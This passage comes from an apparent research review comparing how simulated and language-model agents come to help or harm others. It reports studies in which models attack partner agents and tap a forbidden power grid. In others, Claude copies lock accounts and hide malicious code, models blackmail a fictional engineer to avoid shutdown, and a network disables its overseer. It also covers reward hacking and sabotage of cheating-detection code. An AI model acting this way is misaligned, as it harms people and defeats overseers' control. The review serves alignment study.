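A further experiment allowed the network's internal representation to change after training, but only in ways that preserved its judgments. Balogh tested three networks on 162 starting situations each, some of which required them to answer a person without using a harmful word. They caused no avoidable harm in any of the 486 episodes. The same reward-seeking policy without a veto caused avoidable harm in 144 of the 162 situations. The veto reduced the child's own average reward by about two-thirds, from 68.7 to 22.7.

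For this to work, Balogh had to give the child the scale of harm, an accurate model of the world's rules and a complete list of the 27 kinds of action in context that matter for care. The child learned a value for each kind, or which actions to allow. The experiments are better evidence that concern for others can survive further training than that an agent will discover it.

### Is a veto a form of care?

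Balogh's veto counts an unmet request as harm, so it can require an agent to act, whereas a ban on harmful actions would normally leave the agent free to do nothing. When a request is about to expire and the water is clean, the veto allows the child only to bring the water. This behavior is care-like in its effects. It also passes the practical check of what happens when the need is removed, since the child goes back to its own task when nobody is thirsty.

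The veto still produces a different kind of help from homeostatic coupling. Yoshida and Man's feeder weighs its partner's need against its own. With a w of 0.5, it should stop helping a partner with low energy if its own risk rises from 10 percent to more than 50. Under the veto, the child has to serve the request however much reward its own task offers, but it does no more than the veto requires. If the water is clean and a request has two steps left, the child is allowed to wait one step, so if its own task offers a high reward, it will work first and serve the person at the last moment. A coupled feeder has a reason to help sooner, because it gains reward when its partner's need falls and later rewards count for less.

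The veto also protects only those the designer included. In one experiment, Balogh gave the child an action that switched the mother off so she could not interrupt its work. The child did better by using it when the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task. Disabling the mother counts as aggression-like behavior, since it removes another agent. The child could learn to do this and also to care for thirsty people, because the scale of harm covered them but not her.

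Bad information can also weaken the veto. Suppose a fraction f of what the child learns about an action comes from a source that always calls it harmless. The value of letting a request expire then rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × (1 − f) + f, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when f is 37.5 percent. Poisoning reaches the threshold when f is 50 percent, so the child would begin to neglect people before it was willing to poison them. This order depends on the values Balogh chose, and swapping them would reverse it.

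Similarly, the success of the veto doesn't show that care is easier to add than aggression. Balogh notes that the strictest version preserves wrong values as well as it preserves right ones. If the labels were reversed, the child would have to do harm, no matter how much it lost by doing so.

### Which additions are necessary?

Each of these additions was enough to produce some kind of help in at least one world. Coupling produced feeding and rescue, guilt produced giving that left the giver worse off, and selection among close relatives produced parental feeding. A reward for another agent's options led agents to open doors and protect a leader. Balogh's veto, together with everything supplied alongside it, led agents to answer requests.

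When researchers remove an addition and the behavior disappears, they show only that their own design needed it. Yoshida and Man call an internal motivation for others' well-being a minimal requirement for prosocial behavior. Nothing else worked in their three worlds, but the parent agents in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' study fed their infants without any drive or reward. Wang and colleagues had to match cooperators with each other when every agent had its own reward network, but not when the agents shared one. Even Balogh's veto is necessary only if the reward from the child's own task has no limit. If the value that the child places on any action always lies between −M and M, a penalty of more than 2M also prevents every avoidable harm.

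When help never benefits the helper, training and selection can favor it for its effect on the recipient only if the recipient's outcome affects the helper's reward, its chances of leaving descendants or the actions available to it. The same requirement applies to harm that never benefits the attacker, which is why Hughes and colleagues' self-interested agents pressed neither the Give button nor the Take button.

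## How language-model agents treat others, and what training changes

Most of the simulated agents so far started with random networks and came to harm or help others through reward or selection. An agent built on a language model starts with what the model learned from human writing and from its developers' training, which teaches it to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests. To turn such a model into an agent, a researcher describes a world and the possible actions in a prompt, and a program carries out whichever action the model writes.

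In the simulations below, researchers did not train the models any further. An agent's first move depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt, and its later moves mostly do too. In this respect it is more like a mouse with inherited circuits than an agent in Gathering. Of the five measures of readiness, the ones that still apply are mainly how often a behavior appears and how wide a range of environments it appears in. Further training can override what a model learned earlier, as it did when small language models learned to be greedy from rewards for their own points.

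### Two starving agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami let agents both attack and share energy, which few other experiments do. The agents live on a grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent gains 50 units by stepping on a food source and dies if its energy drops below zero. It can transfer any amount of energy to another agent in view, or kill that agent and take its energy. The prompt lists these rules but gives the agent no goal, not even survival.

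In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once with the standard prompt and once with a sentence added to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in "game" | Shared in "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
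| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the standard prompt, three models attacked, two shared, and three did neither. Agents in many trials searched for food together until both died.

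The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests there were six. The standard deviations also fit six trials. If only one trial out of n has a nonzero result, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √n. Claude Sonnet 4 shared in one trial, and its figures give 0.816 / 0.333, which is about √6. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five trials out of six. With so few trials, the zeros are weak evidence. A model with a 25 percent chance of attacking in each trial would have an 18 percent chance of not attacking in any of the six.

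The two actions also affect the agent's own survival differently. An agent that stays still can last about 20 steps. Killing the other agent adds up to 20 more, while each unit of energy given away shortens the giver's life by one step and lengthens the other's by one. A purely self-interested agent would therefore attack. GPT-4o mostly did, but five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly gave energy away.

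Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing. Another of their experiments makes a single instinct unlikely, because how readily a model protected itself didn't predict how it treated a partner. They told agents to fetch a treasure, which in one version lay behind a poison zone the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o refused to cross in two-thirds of trials, which fits their interpretation, but so did Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that shared most. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its partner in half the trials, yet walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1 also always walked in, and it neither attacked nor shared.

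They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but two of the larger models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The results are therefore better evidence of how much models differ than of how current models would behave.

In a larger world with plenty of food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. It thus shifted from sharing to attacking when food ran out, much as agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce. But the Gathering agents had learned over millions of steps that shooting brought them apples, whereas GPT-4o had no such experience.

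### What one sentence in the prompt can do

Telling GPT-4o that it was playing a game cut its attacks from five of six trials to one of six. If telling it this made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 percent of the time, so the effect is likely but not certain. When told the same thing, GPT-4o-mini began to share, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked because it took the situation as a real threat to its survival.

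Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a less dramatic explanation of why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations it had learned from human writing, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it the way such stories about AI often go. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the prompt gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

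A world with two starving characters and an explicit option to kill also resembles the opening of a survival story. Mentioning a game may have changed which kind of text GPT-4o was continuing. Its messages to its victims fit this reading, since they combine violence with polite, businesslike language, such as "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." It would also explain why GPT-4o refused to give people tumors in Thorstad's thought experiment, because a direct question about harming people is closer to what safety training covers than a list of grid coordinates and energy levels. Nobody has tested this explanation on GPT-4o, though, and different versions of the model may behave differently.

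### Harming people who are not in the game

GPT-4o had harmed other simulated agents, but in *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave agents a way to survive by harming humans. Four copies of one model had to last 13 turns, and each agent lost 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw power from a shared battery or tap a city grid, which supplied 10 units at a time. The prompt stated that the grid served hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was forbidden and harmed people. Agents could also give each other power if they met at a table.

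Each agent needed 12.5 units to last to the end. In the scarce condition, each started with 10 units and the battery held 10 more, which was exactly enough if each agent drew 2.5. In the plentiful condition, each started with 30 and needed nothing from the battery. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times in each condition. The table gives the average number of forbidden taps per run for six of them.

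| Model | Taps when power was plentiful | Taps when power was scarce | Agents surviving scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

Scarcity made some models do more harm, but the amount of harm depended more on the model than on scarcity. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid about 25 times per run even when no agent needed power. Under scarcity, four taps would have covered everyone without the battery, but the agents made 36. This looks more like a habit of collecting power than a response to danger. The prompt may have encouraged it by naming survival as the primary goal and urging agents to act rather than negotiate.

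The models that did not tap the grid did not take care of each other either. More than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents ran out of power, although sharing the battery equally would have saved them all. Agents of every model rarely gave each other power. GPT-4o-mini gave most often under scarcity, 1.6 times per run. Giving took more effort than tapping, though, because an agent could walk to the grid by itself and then tap it every turn, but could give power only after two agents had moved to the same table.

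Mohammadi and Yavari then added a form of guilt. After an agent tapped the grid, its next few prompts included a message that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. They added a similar message of satisfaction after an agent gave power, received it or spent time at the table. Under scarcity, the average number of taps fell from 36 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The guilt message caused most of the drop, since Gemini still tapped 33 times with the satisfaction message alone.

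They argue that such feedback works much better than describing the feelings in the prompt from the start. That was true of Qwen, which still tapped about 21 times with only the description. But for Gemini, the description worked about as well as the feedback, with 8.5 taps.

With plentiful power, the description raised the number of gifts Qwen's agents gave from none to 19.4 per run, but under scarcity the number rose only to 1.9. This giving fails the practical check for care-like behavior, which is whether the behavior stops when the need is removed, because the agents gave most when nobody needed anything. The promise of satisfaction from giving seems to have led them to give for its own sake.

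For these models, the "something extra" that reduced harm was a sentence or two of text, with no change to the network. Text can just as easily have the opposite effect. When Kutasov and colleagues told a model that it would stop at nothing to achieve its goals, it misbehaved more often.

### Copies of one model that sabotaged each other

Current models have shown clearer hostility toward each other in an experiment with more realistic work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes episodes in which three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program and were each told to use a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed.

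Every model tested soon treated the others as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage them. Agents locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' processes. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. No one had requested or rewarded sabotage. This is close to what the chess robot argument predicts, since stopping agents that were in the way helped with the task.

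The endings varied by model over 120 episodes each. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never settled, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. Many apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

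Mythos 5 did not always avoid harm, even when its agents reached a truce. In some episodes, one agent won by force before giving the others their access back. Some agents agreed to settle the dispute by testing which version of the program ran fastest. In one case, the agent using Rust, a fast language, privately planned to propose criteria that looked neutral but would favor Rust.

Conflict came first among the Claude agents, as it did among the small networks that learned extortion before cooperation, but for different reasons. The networks changed through training over many games, while the Claude agents changed their behavior within four hours as they learned why the others kept interfering. Anthropic had also made the agents' goals incompatible, so none could finish its own task by helping another. The experiment shows that hostility can arise easily when goals conflict this way, but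 the agents had no equally useful way to help.

### Teams that neglect people

When goals conflict only partly, much of the damage comes from neglect. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who share a resource, and compared giving each person their own agent with having a single coordinator agent serve everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent with Sonnet 5. A single coordinator achieved 64 percent with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5.

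Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. Some agents also behaved in ways that look more like aggression. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

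These interventions count as aggression-like because of their effect on the person whose job stops. But the group usually scored higher in episodes that included them than in other episodes of the same scenario. An agent that stops a minor job so that an important one can finish somewhat resembles the hub agents that fired to protect a shared supply of apples.

In a second setting, up to 16 people placed a shared food order or booking, and one of them had a particular request. Most teams overrode that request at least once. Part of the cause was unread messages rather than disregard. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working text before it acted in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with and without a rule that an agent must read its messages before ordering. Agents honored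 the request in 73 percent of reruns with the rule and 46 percent of those without it.

The third setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. When Opus 5 agents failed an urgent patient, they had often booked a later day instead of moving anyone, which neglects one patient out of reluctance to inconvenience another. With instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, their success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator without those instructions. The agents were evidently able to look after urgent patients, but without the instructions they did not treat moving someone else's appointment as part of their job.

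Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of such neglect in teams with a common goal. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

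With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The test data included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Each programmer in a team worked on its own part, and teams less often ran the whole program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Among runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the estimated difference was 4 points.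 Giving one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program raised the score by 26 points. Teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but these behaviors explained that gap less clearly.

The agents neglected patients without any sign of hostility. They gained nothing by missing patients, and the same model caught far more of them when it worked alone. Balogh's child network ignored thirsty people when their thirst had no effect on its reward. Here, the patients' safety was part of the stated goal, but the agents failed them because no agent on the team had the task of checking. A group can therefore provide little care even when each agent in it is disposed to help.

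### How a narrow lesson in harm spreads

The studies above tested models as their developers had trained them. Researchers have also trained models on a narrow kind of harmful or caring behavior and looked for changes in their other behavior.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were hostile or dangerous. In some, it recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these eight questions. On a wider set of questions, the trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

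The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. In a comparison experiment, the user explained that they needed insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code, but its other answers stayed normal. Without that explanation, the model seems to have picked up the implied character of an assistant that secretly harms its users and carried it into its other answers.

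*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a stronger effect from other narrow material, such as bad medical advice, with up to 40 percent of answers being harmful. But the change can be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored normal behavior by training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples.

These studies mostly tested models' written answers to questions. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also tested models' actions, and they used reinforcement learning to teach the narrow behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem. They then trained it on real tasks where these tricks earned full reward.

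At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials, though nobody had rewarded sabotage. Ordinary safety training in conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the bad behavior remained when it worked with tools. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the security class, training on the same act led to much less misbehavior elsewhere when the act no longer implied bad intentions.

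### How lessons in care spread

The most detailed results in the opposite direction come from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested models in fictional situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15 percent. Training on new examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1 percent. But these models had been trained on situations much like the test, and they did worse on a broader assessment than a model trained in another way.

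That model had learned from conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, with no temptation of its own to resist. Yet 3 million tokens (words and word fragments) of this advice produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resisted temptation. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

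In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In other tests, improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the improvements would last through training that rewards cheating, the situation MacDiarmid and colleagues created.

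In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, is less optimistic. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that generalize further than plain examples of good behavior, but also that even Claude Opus 4.5 gives somewhat different answers about "Claude's" beliefs and its own.

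### Does harm spread further than care?

Two training results seem to show that language models learn harm more readily than care, but the comparison is weak and would be even if the models and amounts of text were the same. Training on about 6,000 examples of flawed code made a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to selected questions hostile. Training on 10,000 examples of resisted temptation removed only a third of Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior, in situations much like the training examples. Soares would probably see these results as support for the aggression-first view.

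Both sets of tests measure harm. Betley and colleagues counted hostile answers, and Kutasov and colleagues counted blackmail and sabotage. A model that stops blackmailing people has become less harmful, but that doesn't show it would feed or rescue anyone. The starting points also limit what each experiment could find. GPT-4o began with no hostile answers to the selected questions, so training could raise the number but not lower it, even if the model were trained in care.

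The training data also differed. The flawed code was narrow, whereas Kutasov and colleagues covered many kinds of dilemma and repeatedly revised their examples to find what worked. Even if careful design makes care spread widely, we don't know how far kindness would spread from a narrow set of carelessly designed training examples.

Examples of harm may affect these models more for a more basic reason. Training changes a network more when an example differs from what the network would have produced. An example that the network would produce with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted temptation 78 percent of the time, so an example of an AI resisting carries only about 0.4 bits. If a helpful assistant would secretly write flawed code 1 percent of the time, an example of it doing so carries 6.6 bits, more than 18 times as much. This is a rough illustration,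 since a model learns from every word of an example and not only from the choice it describes.

If this is the explanation, models learn harm more readily than care because they were first trained to be helpful, and the pattern should reverse in a model that starts out hostile. OpenAI's repair of its affected model with a few hundred harmless examples fits that prediction. So does the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that training examples of good behavior reduced later misbehavior more when the good behavior followed an instruction to be ruthless, where a model would be least likely to predict it. A direct test would start with a model that harms and helps about equally often, train one copy on harmful examples and another on helpful ones, and then give both copies the chance to attack or rescue someone.
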